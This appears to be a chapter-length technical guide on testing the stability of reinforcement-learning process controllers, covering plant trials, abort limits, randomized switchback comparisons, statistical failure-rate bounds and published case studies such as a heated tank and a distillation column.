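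The plant's gain should determine which flows to test between the training points. Because the tank's gain is inversely proportional to its flow, the natural midpoint between full and half flow is their geometric mean, √(1 × 0.5), or 71 percent of full flow. If the policy's slope is the same throughout, the gain margin there should be close to 2.0, the geometric mean of 2.8 and 1.4. A measured value of 1.5 would mean that the policy's slope rises between the training points. The engineer would then test the midpoints of the two smaller intervals and continue until each result is within, say, 20 percent of its neighbors.

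The fourth flow should lie beyond the training range, for example at 40 percent, to show how quickly the policy deteriorates there. The tests should also include points on both sides of any known change in the plant, such as a valve reaching its minimum opening or a reaction passing its peak yield.

### Detecting extrapolation

A running plant will sometimes operate outside the tested conditions, however many the engineer tests. Software can compare each measurement with its range in the training data, but this check misses unfamiliar combinations of measurements. For example, the tank's controller might have been trained at 50 percent flow and at 40 percent power, but never at both together.

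An autoencoder can detect such combinations. This network compresses its inputs into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. Training on normal data teaches it the usual relationships between the variables, so its reconstruction error tends to be larger when those relationships break down. In *HOFLON*, an autoencoder for the polymer reactor compresses 11 states and actions into four numbers. At each step, the controller chooses the action a that maximizes

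Q(s, a) − λ₁·(reconstruction error) − λ₂·(change in action)²

where s is the current state, Q the predicted long-term reward, and λ₁ and λ₂ fixed weights. The reconstruction error is only a penalty here, so a high enough predicted reward can outweigh it. For an alarm, the engineer could instead set a threshold that 99 percent of normal records stay below.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning-Augmented Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Process Postdecision State-Value Functions* (Li and Lee, 2026) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a standard deviation with each prediction. The standard deviation generally grows with distance from the training data. The paper's controller for a simulated reactor adds a multiple of it to the predicted future cost, which steers the plant away from unfamiliar states. The standard deviation could also be used to trigger an alarm.

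These methods use only the variables in their input. If the tank's flow halves and no meter records it, the temperature and power may each look normal for a while. The one-step comparison described for certificates can reveal the change.

An alarm shows that the policy is operating outside the conditions it was trained on, but the loop isn't necessarily about to become unstable. If the software switches to the fallback controller, that controller must also work at the current throughput. With the tank at one third of its flow, the gentle PI settings would cause faster-growing oscillations than the policy they replaced.

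## Setpoint and disturbance trials on a running plant

Each trial on the running plant takes an hour or more and can spoil product, so an engineer can run only a few dozen, compared with thousands in a simulator.

### Before the first step

The engineer first freezes the policy by stopping training and turning off any random variation that the algorithm adds to its actions in order to learn. The code that scales the inputs and filters the outputs also stays fixed. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a trial without this precaution, in which a learned controller's energy savings at a cooling plant grew over three months. Possible causes included more training data, software fixes and cooler weather, but their effects cannot be separated using the trial's record.

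The pass criteria also need to be written down before the trial, because almost any single bad run can be explained away afterwards. For the heated tank, they might be an average error of at most 0.2 °C at the end of each run, an overshoot below 25 percent, and swings that are each less than half the size of the one before.

**Abort limits.** Suppose the trial runs at 60 °C and the fallback controller takes over when the thermometer reads 66 °C. This limit alone would not protect the tank. If the policy is applying full power at that moment, the reading keeps rising for the 2 minutes of dead time and reaches 94 °C, above the 90 °C at which the liquid decomposes. The engineer therefore also restricts the policy's output, say to between 10 and 30 percent power. From 66 °C, the reading can then rise only to about 68.5 °C before the fallback's first action takes effect.

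The output limits can hide an unstable loop, however. A policy that switches the heater between 10 and 30 percent makes the temperature swing by only about 3 °C either side of 60 °C, so the trial never reaches the abort temperature. A second rule should end the trial if the heater keeps switching between its limits, or if three swings in a row are each larger than the one before.

Lakhani, Chowdhury and Lu (2021), in *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning*, propose a rule based on accumulated error. They first run a cautious, stable PID controller and record its total error. In each later run, that controller takes over as soon as the accumulated error exceeds the recorded total. They tested the rule only in simulation, but it is easy to add to a plant trial.

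The fallback controller needs its own test before the policy runs. An operator can bring the tank to 66 °C by hand and switch on the fallback, then disconnect the policy's computer and check that the fallback takes over automatically.

In a bumpless transfer, the new controller starts from the heater's present power, so the power does not jump. For a PI controller, this means setting the integral term to the present power minus the proportional term. This method is right for a planned handover but poor for an abort, when the present power may be the problem. If the policy has driven the tank to 66 °C with 30 percent power, a bumpless transfer to the gentle PI controller lets the temperature reach almost 70 °C and keeps it above 66 °C for about ten minutes. Starting the integral term at the value that normally holds 60 °C instead limits the peak to 68.5 °C and brings the temperature back below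 66 °C in a little over three minutes.

### Setpoint steps and load steps

A setpoint step shows how the policy follows a new target, and a load step shows how it handles an unannounced disturbance. The engineer can create a load step by adding a fixed bias to the heater command, as in the offset test.

Both kinds of trial are necessary because a policy can memorize the right power for each setpoint but has to infer a load from the temperature. Consider the tank policy with a slope of 1.5 percent per degree, which supplies the correct steady power at every setpoint but has no integral action. The table compares it with the gentle PI controller in noise-free simulations lasting an hour, with both controllers acting continuously:

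| | PI controller | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Setpoint raised by 2 °C** | | |
| Overshoot | 11% | 14% |
| Settling time, to within 0.1 °C | 20 min | 9 min |
| Integrated absolute error | 12 °C·min | 8 °C·min |
| Total heater movement | 4 points | 8 points |
| **Heater delivers 2 points less than commanded** | | |
| Largest error | 1.3 °C | 1.1 °C |
| Error after an hour | 0 °C | 1.0 °C |
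| Integrated absolute error | 14 °C·min | 57 °C·min |

The policy settles in less than half the time in the setpoint trial, but it accumulates four times as much error in the load trial, where the benchmark rule would stop it after about 17 minutes.

The steps should start small and grow. The earlier policy whose slope rises from 1.5 to 6 beyond 1 °C would pass a 1 °C step but might start a growing oscillation after a 4 °C step. Each size needs testing in both directions, since a learned policy can recover well from one side and slowly from the other. Because the largest steps always come last, the plant may have changed by the time they are run. Repeating the smallest step at the end is a simple check for this.

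### Measuring the response

The measures in the table, and one more, have the following definitions:

- **Overshoot** is how far the measurement goes past the new setpoint, as a percentage of the step.
- **Settling time** is the time after which the error stays within a stated band for the rest of the record.
- **Integrated absolute error** is ∫|e| dt, the area between the measurement and the setpoint.
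- **Decay ratio** is the height of one peak above the final value divided by the height of the peak before it. A ratio above one means that the oscillation is growing.
- **Actuator effort** is the total movement of the actuator, Σ|uₖ₊₁ − uₖ|, where uₖ is the action at update k.

In a linear loop, percent overshoot and decay ratio are the same for every step size. If they change markedly between a 1 °C and a 4 °C step, the loop is nonlinear over that range, and its response to an 8 °C step cannot be predicted from those two trials.

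Noise inflates most of these measures. Suppose the thermometer gives one reading a minute, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. The highest of 60 readings is then typically about 0.7 °C above the true temperature. On a 2 °C step, a loop that did not overshoot would appear to overshoot by 35 percent. A perfectly steady tank would accumulate about 14 °C·min of integrated absolute error in an hour, as much as the PI controller's whole response to the load step. Noise inflates actuator effort even more. With one-minute updates, the policy passes the noise on to the heater and moves it by about 30 points an hour at rest, compared with 8 points for the setpoint step.

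Blank trials show how much of a score comes from background variation. The engineer records the plant for the same length of time without making a step and calculates the same measures. A response counts as real only if its score is clearly outside the range of the blank scores. The blank scores also include the effect of slow drift in the feed, which a calculation based on sensor noise alone would miss.

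To reduce the noise, the engineer can repeat a step several times, align the records at the moment of the step and average them before calculating any measure. Four repeats halve the noise. Calculating a measure for each record and then averaging the results is less effective, because each result already contains the upward bias. The engineer should average up and down steps separately, since combining them would hide any difference between the two directions.

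### Alternating with the old controller

If a PI controller runs one week and the learned policy runs the next, any difference in performance may come from other things that changed between the weeks. The EXL-50U comparison has the same weakness because PID always ran first. A better design is to split the trial into many blocks of time and pick the controller for each block at random.

Alternating the controllers regularly is not enough, because the alternation can line up with the plant's schedule. With four-hour blocks and eight-hour shifts, the old controller could run in the first half of every shift and the policy in the second. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) points out that any fixed block length creates a regular pattern in time, and studies blocks of random length as a remedy. For the tank, it would be simpler to toss a coin for each pair of blocks to decide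 which controller goes first, which also gives both controllers equal time.

The previous controller still affects the first part of every block, so the analysis has to exclude it. The cooling-plant trial switched controllers daily and discarded the first two hours of data after each handover. It then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and building load, and found energy savings of 9 and 13 percent at two sites.

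*Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) finds that the worst-case error of the estimate is smallest when the experimenter randomly chooses the treatment again about once per carryover period, the time for which an earlier treatment still has an effect. For the tank, that would mean a new choice about every half hour. Longer blocks are more practical on a process plant, because each handover carries its own risk and each block has to contain a complete response.

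The number of random assignments limits what the comparison can show, however many readings it collects. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) gives the example of a price experiment that covers 20,000 ride requests in 20 blocks and therefore has only 20 independent assignments. The paper's test calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two treatments were equally good. With J usable blocks, each equally likely to get either treatment, this probability can't be lower than 1/2^J. The minimum with four blocks is 1 in 16, so a test at the 5 percent level needs at least five. A test for a difference in either direction can need more.

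A trial of home energy controllers shows how a randomized schedule can also limit damage. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control* (2024) rotated four controllers among four houses in shuffled order for 48 days. The schedule never assigned the learned controller or the predictive one to the same house on two consecutive days, which gave the team time to find a failure before it affected the next day. The handover was at 15:00, when few electric cars were charging.

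### A week on the heated tank

The following schedule uses all 168 hours of one production week, at full flow and a normal setpoint of 60 °C:

| Work | Runs | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Blank records, handover tests and abort drills | – | 12 |
| Policy: setpoint steps of 1, 2 and 4 °C, up and down, each out and back | 12 × 1.5 h | 18 |
| Policy: heater bias of 1, 2 and 4 points, plus and minus, each on and off | 12 × 1.5 h | 18 |
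| Both controllers in random order, 12 pairs | 24 × 4 h | 96 |
| Reserve for aborted and spoiled runs | – | 24 |

The policy settles in about ten minutes, but each run lasts an hour and a half because slow faults take longer to appear. An oscillation that repeats every 24 minutes, like the one the late analyser caused, completes almost four cycles in that time. The longer record also leaves time to check that an apparent offset has stopped shrinking. Each run begins only when the temperature has been steady for 20 minutes, so all runs start from nearly the same state.

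The step and bias sizes fit the limits set earlier. The 4 °C setpoint steps take the heater to 12 or 28 percent, just inside the policy's permitted range. Even with a bias of 4 points on top of 30 percent, the tank could not get hotter than 88 °C.

Each load step should come right after the setpoint step of the same size, rather than after all the setpoint steps. The policy in the earlier table would then fail in the eighth hour, when a bias of 1 point leaves the temperature 0.5 °C off target, and the engineer could stop and add integral action before trying larger steps.

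Each four-hour block of the comparison starts with an hour that the analysis ignores. The heater then runs for an hour and a half with a bias of 2 points and for the same time without it. The 24 blocks produce 4,320 usable readings but only 12 independent comparisons. If the difference in integrated error varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 4 °C·min, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average difference is about ±2.5 °C·min, or 18 percent of the PI controller's score. The week's data would easily show that a policy had four times the PI controller's error, but they could not distinguish a policy that is 10 percent better from one that is 5 percent worse.

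The policy's own step trials provide even less evidence, with one run for each size and direction. All were run at one flow and close to one setpoint, so testing the other operating points in the earlier test matrix would take more weeks. Other field trials are often short too. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) reviews 12 field studies of advanced heating control. Only five lasted more than two weeks, and four lasted less than one week. The studies report savings from 2 to 50 percent.

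### The two-tank experiment

An early laboratory trial on process equipment came close to this design for setpoint steps. Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Shallow Controllers*, trained a level controller directly on a tank that a pump refills from a second tank. The policy was a PID controller with four learned weights, and training took about 40 minutes of operation. If a trial version controlled the level too poorly, the software switched to PID settings known to be stable, so the next step could start from a steady level.

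For the evaluation, they fixed the weights and stepped the level between 60, 65 and 63 cm, with four minutes for each step. They compared the result with a standard tuning rule based on a plant model and with a commercial autotuner. The learned column averages three training runs, and the error is divided by the step size:

| | Learned PID | Tuning rule | Autotuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated absolute error | 39 | 48 | 54 |
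| Overshoot | 6% | 8% | 9% |
| Settling time | 127 s | 215 s | 160 s |

They then repeated the steps with the outflow valve half closed, and again with weaker settings in the inner loop that controls the pump's flow. Across the normal and two changed conditions, the three learned controllers had average errors between 43 and 49, compared with 55 for the tuning rule and 70 for the autotuner.

With a settling time of 215 seconds, a four-minute run on this tank leaves only 25 seconds of record after settling, too little to reveal a slow oscillation. The runs also included no load steps. Both limitations matter less for a PID controller, whose integral term removes offset and whose response scales with the size of the step, than they would for a neural network tested the same way.

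### The factory heating network

On larger equipment, differences in starting conditions can distort a comparison between controllers. When Lademann and colleagues tested a learned policy on a research factory's heating network, the supply temperature fell further below target than under the rule-based controller. The total reward was −297 for the learned policy and −95 for the rule-based controller, but some of that difference may come from the starting states. The team could control the heat demand, electricity demand and production mode during the three-day runs, but not the initial temperatures in the storage tanks. A run that begins with hot tanks can use stored heat that its controller didn't have to produce.

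To reduce this problem, they also compared scores that depend less on the starting state and the length of the run, such as cost per kilowatt-hour. The learned policy was 18 percent cheaper than the rules in simulation but about 4 percent more expensive on the plant. One three-day result per controller is not enough to tell whether the 4 percent difference is more than ordinary variation. Repeated, randomized runs would have shown this, but each controller would have had to run in long blocks because the storage carries heat over from one run to the next.

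The fallback in this study was designed for continuous operation. In production mode, the buffer tank was allowed to range from 45 to 85 °C, and the learned policy resumed automatically once the temperature was back within those limits. Scores from such a setup measure the policy and the fallback together. In a stability trial, the policy should stay off after an abort until an engineer has found the cause, and the report should give the number of aborts. The team has published its data, and *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System* lists records at one-minute intervals from real and simulated runs of the learned controller and two others. Readers can check these records for oscillations that don't show in the averages.

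### The ENEOS distillation column

The best-known industrial case is the butadiene column in Japan that has run under a learned controller for more than four years. Everything published about its performance comes from the vendor, Yokogawa, and the plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials. Previously, the column had no automatic controller to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Control Global reports that operators did this by adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes.

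According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers trained the policy on a simulator and checked its actions against past records, including periods when problems had occurred, and then against live data. For six months, operators reviewed each recommendation and manually entered the ones they accepted. This review catches unreasonable actions but does not fully test stability, because an operator who rejects a bad action also interrupts any oscillation it might have contributed to. When the policy controlled the valves directly, it worked within rule-based limits, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch it off.

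The first continuous run lasted 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022. No operator had to take over, and the column made no off-specification product. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and the plant formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after almost a year of testing. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the same policy remained usable after the plant was modified during the shutdown, and that steam use was 40 percent lower than under manual control.

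The two company releases and the 2026 article report no stability tests. They include no step responses, settling times, deliberate disturbances or margins, and no data on how much the level varied. The column was exposed to real disturbances, including rain, snow and changes in feed composition, and years of service without reported problems from the model are stronger evidence than a few clean step tests. But without the size of each disturbance and the response to it, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the loop has a large or small margin.

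The steam figure compares the policy with an earlier period of manual control. *Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits* examined this kind of before-and-after comparison using energy records from 639 buildings and a simulated change of control. Choosing the old or new control at random each day estimated the savings more accurately, typically in 36 weeks instead of 104, and the advantage was clearest when something unrelated to the control changed in the building. At the column, random days of manual control would have required adjusting the valves by hand every 15 minutes again.

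## What a finite number of tests can establish

The week of trials on the heated tank gives the engineer a few dozen step responses. If the policy passes every test, the natural conclusion is that it is stable. But this follows only with four further premises:

- Each trial lasted long enough to reveal a loop that never settles.
- The trials included the conditions the plant will meet in use, or a fair sample of them.
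- Between the tested conditions, the loop behaves much as it does at them.
- The plant, the policy and the instruments have not changed since.

Longer records can settle the point about duration. The other points concern untested conditions, so no number of passed trials can establish them. Suppose the tank's policy reads the flow and has passed every trial at full and half flow. Three extra ReLUs can add a spike to its output that reaches 30 percentage points of power at 72 percent of design flow and vanishes below 71 and above 73 percent. The spike would not change any reading in the existing records, but at 72 percent flow it would leave the tank about 16 °C too hot. Training is unlikely to produce exactly this spike, but that is a belief about the policy that does not come from the trials.

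### Trials as random draws

One way to fill the gap is statistical. Suppose the engineer draws the conditions of each trial at random from those the plant will meet in use, independently of the other trials. If the policy fails in a fraction p of those conditions, it passes N trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that N passes leave open at 95 percent confidence:

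p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

This is roughly 3/N.

| Passes without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The number of state variables does not appear in the formula, so a distillation column needs no more trials than a tank. Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2019), in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, use this advantage in their method for validating neural controllers. Their method also allows a few failures if the engineer plans more trials. For a 5 percent limit, allowing one failure raises the number of planned trials from 59 to 93.

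The scalar plant with a limited actuator recovers only from starts between −1 and 1. If the engineer draws starts uniformly at random from −1.05 to 1.05, about 4.8 percent of them lead to failure, yet all 20 trials pass with probability 0.38. The statistical claim that the failure rate is below 14 percent is still correct, but 20 passes don't prove that every start in the range is safe. A worst-case search would find the edge of the safe region much faster, but its trials can't count toward the failure rate because they aren't drawn at random.

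A small failure rate per upset can add up over the life of a plant. If the tank has one large upset a month, it has 120 in ten years. At a failure rate of 1 percent, the chance of at least one failure in that time is 70 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that this chance is no more than 5 percent would take about 7,000 passes without a failure. At an hour and a half each, the trials would last more than a year.

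### When the draws are not fair

Trials on a running plant are rarely independent. Suppose the engineer runs 59 trials in three days, and whether the policy copes depends mainly on the composition of that day's feed. The trials then amount to about three independent draws, and three passes do not rule out a failure rate of up to 63 percent. Correlation within a trial is not a problem. Nascimento, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2024) note in *Probabilistically safe controllers based on control barrier functions* that the disturbances in one scenario may depend on each other over time, as long as the scenarios are independent. A long run with thousands of readings therefore still counts as one trial.

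Random tests can easily miss rare upsets. If one upset in 500 is a brief power failure, 299 random draws include no power failure with probability 0.55. The engineer should therefore test power failures separately and report those results separately. Twenty passes would put an upper bound of 14 percent on the failure rate for that upset. Because only one upset in 500 is a power failure, it could then add at most 0.03 percentage points to the overall failure rate, but the overall rate does not show how serious the failure might be.

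The bound also applies only to the plant as it was during the trials. If the scalar plant's growth rate rises to 1.2, the edge moves to 0.83 and the failure rate for the same random starts rises from 4.8 to 21 percent.

Repeated attempts to pass validation weaken the bound. *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023) describes a procedure in which the designer modifies and retrains a network until it passes. A policy with a failure rate of 5 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing 59 trials. If a designer tries ten such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 39 percent. Karg and his coauthors correct for this by dividing the permitted 5 percent chance of passing such a policy by the number of candidates. With ten candidates, each must pass 104 trials instead of 59. All ten can face the same 104 sets of conditions if the designer fixed the candidates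 beforehand. A policy retrained on trials that its predecessor failed needs new trials.

### A reactor controller tested 150,000 times

Xie, Krupa and Bemporad (2026), in *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers*, applied this method to a simulated stirred reactor. A recurrent network set the temperature of the cooling jacket using half-hourly measurements of the reactant's concentration. The network was trained on 100 runs of a predictive controller, together with a candidate Lyapunov function of the relaxed, multi-step kind described earlier.

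The team wanted failure rates of at most 1 in 10,000 with 99.9999 percent confidence. They checked two conditions, namely that the reactor stayed within its temperature and concentration limits and that the Lyapunov function fell as required, with an allowance for measurement noise. The number of runs required was

N = ln(2 / 10⁻⁶) / 10⁻⁴ ≈ 145,087

where the 2 accounts for the two conditions. They simulated 150,000 runs of 40 hours each, and every run met both conditions.

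On a real reactor, those runs would take about 685 years, not counting the time to bring the reactor to each starting state. A year of back-to-back trials would yield 219 runs. If all of them passed, they would show with the usual 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 1.4 percent. Lavaei (2025) also notes in *Data-Driven Stochastic Control* that sampling methods may need millions of separate runs and therefore suit simulators.

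The simulated reactor had the same parameters in every run. Only the starting conditions and measurement noise varied, so the result does not cover a fouled jacket or an unexpected change of feed. The test also falls slightly short of establishing stability, because the stability theorem requires the Lyapunov condition to hold on every run, and the test allows for exceptions in up to 1 run in 10,000.

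The result also does not apply to other networks trained in the same way. Xie and colleagues trained another network to imitate a predictive controller with a much shorter prediction horizon. The network failed from 691 of 2,000 random starts, and the controller it imitated also failed from each of those 691.

### A stability theorem for runs of finite length

The reactor runs ended after 40 hours, but stability concerns what happens as time goes on indefinitely. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, try to bridge this gap for policies trained without a plant model. They consider M independent runs of T steps each. Let c be the squared distance from the target, capped at a value C, and let L be a candidate Lyapunov function that never exceeds α₂·c. The runs pass if the average of

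L(next state) − L(state) + α₃·c(state)

over all steps is at most −ε. The expected squared distance then goes to zero, according to the theorem, with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−2M·[(ε − 2b₁/T^(1−γ)) / b₂]²)

where b₁ = (α₂ + α₃)·C and b₂ = (2α₂ + α₃)·C. The number of runs and their length do different jobs in this formula. More runs reduce the error due to chance, and longer runs reduce the error due to stopping early. The number γ, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the spread of states approaches its long-run form.

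The theorem assumes that this long-run form exists, that γ is known, and that the random starts can fall anywhere near the target. These are strong assumptions for a stability test, since a loop whose deviations grow forever has no long-run form.

A more serious problem is that the theorem as published never applies, because no data can satisfy both of its requirements. Within each run, the changes in L add up to the last value minus the first, so the average can't be lower than −α₂·C/T. A passing result therefore requires ε to be at most α₂·C/T. But the theorem also requires T^(1−γ) to be at least b₁/ε, so ε must be at least (α₂ + α₃)·C/T^(1−γ), which is always more than α₂·C/T.

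The conflict appears in the settings of the paper's experiment, where C is 1,000, α₃ is 0.005, ε is 0.0001, and α₂ is at least 0.01. With α₂ at 0.01, runs longer than 100,000 steps cannot pass, but the theorem requires more than 150,000. The training runs had 250 steps. The experiment, in which a simulated cart balances a pole, does not depend on the theorem. The new algorithm brought the cart and pole to rest from several starts, while a standard algorithm left the cart off target and the pole oscillating.

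### Trials that cover their neighbourhood

If the engineer knows a limit on how fast the loop's response changes between conditions, each trial also bounds the response at nearby conditions. The test conditions then don't need to be drawn at random, and the resulting guarantee is not probabilistic.

Suppose the engineer wants to show that x in the scalar plant moves back toward zero from every start between 0.1 and 0.9. Each short trial measures the rate x' at one start. The plant contributes at most 1 to the slope of x' and the policy at most 2, so x' can't change by more than 3 per unit of x, a limit called a Lipschitz constant. A trial at 0.5 measures a rate of −0.5, so x' must be negative for every start within 0.5/3, or about 0.17, of that point. Where x returns most slowly, the rate is −0.1 and a trial covers only 0.033 on each side, so the engineer needs 12 evenly spaced trials to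 cover the range.

Dividing each of n state variables into 12 equal intervals gives 12^n cells, so testing every cell once takes 12^n trials. Random draws need even more trials to cover every cell, because many land in cells that already contain one. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) gives an upper bound of K·(1 − 1/K)^M on the probability that M random draws leave at least one of K equal cells empty.

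| State variables | Evenly spaced trials | Time at one hour each | Random draws to hit every cell, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 hours | 63 |
| 2 | 144 | 6 days | 1,144 |
| 4 | 20,736 | 2.4 years | 268,000 |
| 6 | 3.0 million | 341 years | 53 million |

The heated tank is already impractical to cover experimentally because it has four state variables. The table also covers only short trials that measure the initial rate. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) explains that over a whole run, the distance between neighboring starts can grow by a factor of up to e^(LT), where L is the Lipschitz constant and T is the length of the run. With L at 1 and T at 3, predicting where runs end therefore requires spacing about 20 times finer in every state variable.

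Placing trials carefully can greatly reduce the number needed. On the scalar plant, five trials at 0.14, 0.27, 0.5, 0.73 and 0.86 cover the same range as the 12 evenly spaced ones, because trials in the middle cover more. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) automates this by adding samples only where the proof still fails. On a standard oscillator with two states, this method needed fewer than 500 samples, compared with 9 million evenly spaced samples in earlier work. The reduction shrinks quickly on harder problems. For another plant with two states, making the region five times as wide raised the number of samples from 96 to almost 117,000.

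Their method succeeded on three of its four main examples, where the Lipschitz constants were between about 10 and 100. The fourth example was a pendulum under a neural controller that reacted very quickly, which gave a constant of about 10,000. The method stopped without a proof after 78,000 samples, although a separate check using the equations showed that the Lyapunov function was valid. A covering argument therefore works best for policies whose output changes gradually with the state.

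The engineer also has to get the Lipschitz constant from something other than the trials. An upper bound on the policy's constant can be calculated from its weights, but bounding the plant's constant requires physical knowledge. Some plants have no such constant. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* uses the example of a wall, where the motion changes abruptly. On a process plant, a relief valve that snaps open or a pump that trips has the same effect, and trials on one side of the jump give no information about the other.

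More specific knowledge of the loop can reduce the number of trials much further. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that use such knowledge. For example, one noise-free record of a linear plant with n states and m inputs can determine the plant's behavior completely if the record has at least n + m steps and the inputs vary enough.

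Another useful property is monotonicity, which means that a run starting above another stays above it. The scalar plant has this property because it has only one state, so its runs can't cross. Two trials, from −0.9 and 0.9, therefore prove that every start in between returns, which 20 random trials could not do. The argument fails for the heated tank if it overshoots, because a run that starts below 60 °C and rises above it has crossed the run that stays at 60 °C.

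### Is proof necessary, or are staged trials enough?

Some researchers hold that only a proof is good enough for a safety-critical plant, mainly because, as Samari and colleagues point out, a finite random sample always leaves room for rare but critical failures. If a single failure could destroy a reactor, a limit of 1 percent or even 0.01 percent on the probability of failure may be unacceptable, and the number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the limit. A certificate rules out such failures within its region, but only if its model is accurate. Samari and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models are often unavailable, and that the available ones tend to be incomplete or too complex to use.

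Practitioners can reply that they do not need to know whether the policy is stable, as long as a fallback controller takes over before a failure does harm. They then have to verify the fallback instead, which is simpler and can be analyzed with ordinary methods. They test the policy with small steps and tight limits at first, then enlarge the steps and loosen the limits as it passes. Most conventional controllers go into service the same way.

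Hirt, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2024) formalize this approach in *Safe and Stable Closed-Loop Learning for Neural-Network-Supported Model Predictive Control*. Their method tunes a predictive controller over a series of runs, starting with settings known to be safe. A Gaussian process estimates how stable the loop would be under other settings, and the method tries only those that look stable even on a pessimistic estimate. Every run is then stable with a chosen probability, provided the real behavior varies smoothly enough for the Gaussian process's error estimates to hold. They demonstrated the method in simulation.

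The case for staged trials depends on the fallback being able to recover the plant when it takes over. Suppose the scalar plant's growth rate may be as high as 1.2, so that recovery is impossible once x exceeds 0.83, and a faulty policy pushes x upward with full force. The fallback then has 0.017 time units to act if the abort limit is 0.8, and 0.19 if the limit is 0.5. The heated tank leaves minutes for the handover, so staged trials are a reasonable basis for running a policy there. A reactor close to thermal runaway may leave too little time. An engineer who can complete only one proof for such a reactor should probably prove that the fallback recovers from every state in which it might take over, because this protects the plant against any policy.

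A fallback does not catch a small offset or a slow oscillation that stays inside the abort limits. Either can continue for months, wasting energy and wearing out a valve. Staged trials limit the damage from an unstable policy, but they don't show that the policy is stable.

### Combining simulation, proof and plant trials

A proof can remove the need to show convergence in trials. *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018) uses the result that a network copying a predictive controller is stable if the original controller provably tolerates the copying error. Each simulated trial checks whether the error stays within the tolerated size until the plant reaches a small region where a simpler controller is known to work. Because the starting states are chosen at random, the number of passes gives a statistical upper bound on the failure rate.

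*Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025) uses the same kind of test for a network that has to act a thousand times a second. It compares the network with the original controller over whole closed-loop runs, because the network's errors in copying that controller can build up.

Plant records can support a proof in a similar way. Suppose a certificate shows that the policy recovers the tank from every start in a certain region, as long as the model's one-step prediction error stays within a bound. The engineer picks 59 days at random from the past year's records and finds that the error never exceeded the bound. With 95 percent confidence, the bound then holds on at least 95 percent of days like these, and on those days the policy will recover the tank from every start in the region. Unlike checking records, 59 successful recovery trials would waste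 product, and they would establish the same percentage only as an average over random starts.

Plant trials can also correct a simulator. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) describe a method that repeats each real trial in simulation under matching conditions. The estimated success rate is

average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result)

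where the second average covers only the paired trials. Suppose the tank's policy passes 98 percent of 1,000 simulated runs. In 40 randomly chosen cases, it passes 39 times in the simulator but only 36 times on the plant. The correction is −7.5 percentage points, so the estimate for the plant is 90.5 percent.

In tests on policies that move objects with a robot arm, this method needed 20 to 25 percent fewer hardware trials for the same precision. Badithela and colleagues note that robotics studies typically rely on 20 to 40 real trials, so the method would save perhaps five to ten. When the simulator matched reality too poorly, the method did not reduce the number of hardware trials. It also estimates an average success rate, so it helps little with rare failures, which may not occur in any of the paired trials.

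For the tank, it makes sense to start with simulation, which can eliminate bad policies with little effort and identify the conditions in which the remaining ones are weakest. If the policy is small enough, a proof can then cover the starting states between the simulated ones. The few plant trials should focus on the assumptions shared by the simulator and the proof, such as those about the dead time, the strength of the heater and the behavior of the real valve.

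### What voids the evidence

Every result so far applies to one set of weights on one plant. Some later changes void only part of the evidence:

| Change | Evidence that no longer holds | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, however brief | All margins, certificates and trials of the policy | Repeat them; measurements of the plant alone remain valid |
| Fouling or wear | Results that assumed the old gain or time constant | Repeat the bump test and compare with the range already tested |
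| New sensor | Results on delay, noise and offset | Calibrate it, measure its lag, recalculate the margins |
| New valve or heater | Results that depend on actuator strength or speed, including the region of attraction | Measure its limits and repeat the largest upsets |
| New control computer or software | Results on timing and on the handover to the fallback | Replay old records through it and repeat the delay and handover tests |

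Retraining has the widest effect because changing any weight can alter the policy's response in any condition. After an hour of fine-tuning, a policy may perform better on average but worse at turndown. The old trials remain useful as a list of conditions to repeat, but their passes no longer count as evidence for the retrained policy.

Replacing a sensor can reduce a controller's gain margin even if the new sensor is as accurate as the old one. If the tank's new thermometer sits in a thicker sleeve that adds a one-minute lag, the gain margin of the policy with a slope of 1.5 percent per degree falls from 2.8 to 2.4. Readings at a steady temperature are the same as before, so a calibration check alone would not reveal the change.

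Fouling happens gradually, so no single event prompts a retest. The engineer can instead set an expiry condition for the test results in advance. If the parameter sweep covered heater gains from 1.6 to 2.4 °C per percent, a monthly bump test can show when the gain is approaching either end. The engineer then extends the sweep or cleans the equipment before the plant leaves the tested range.
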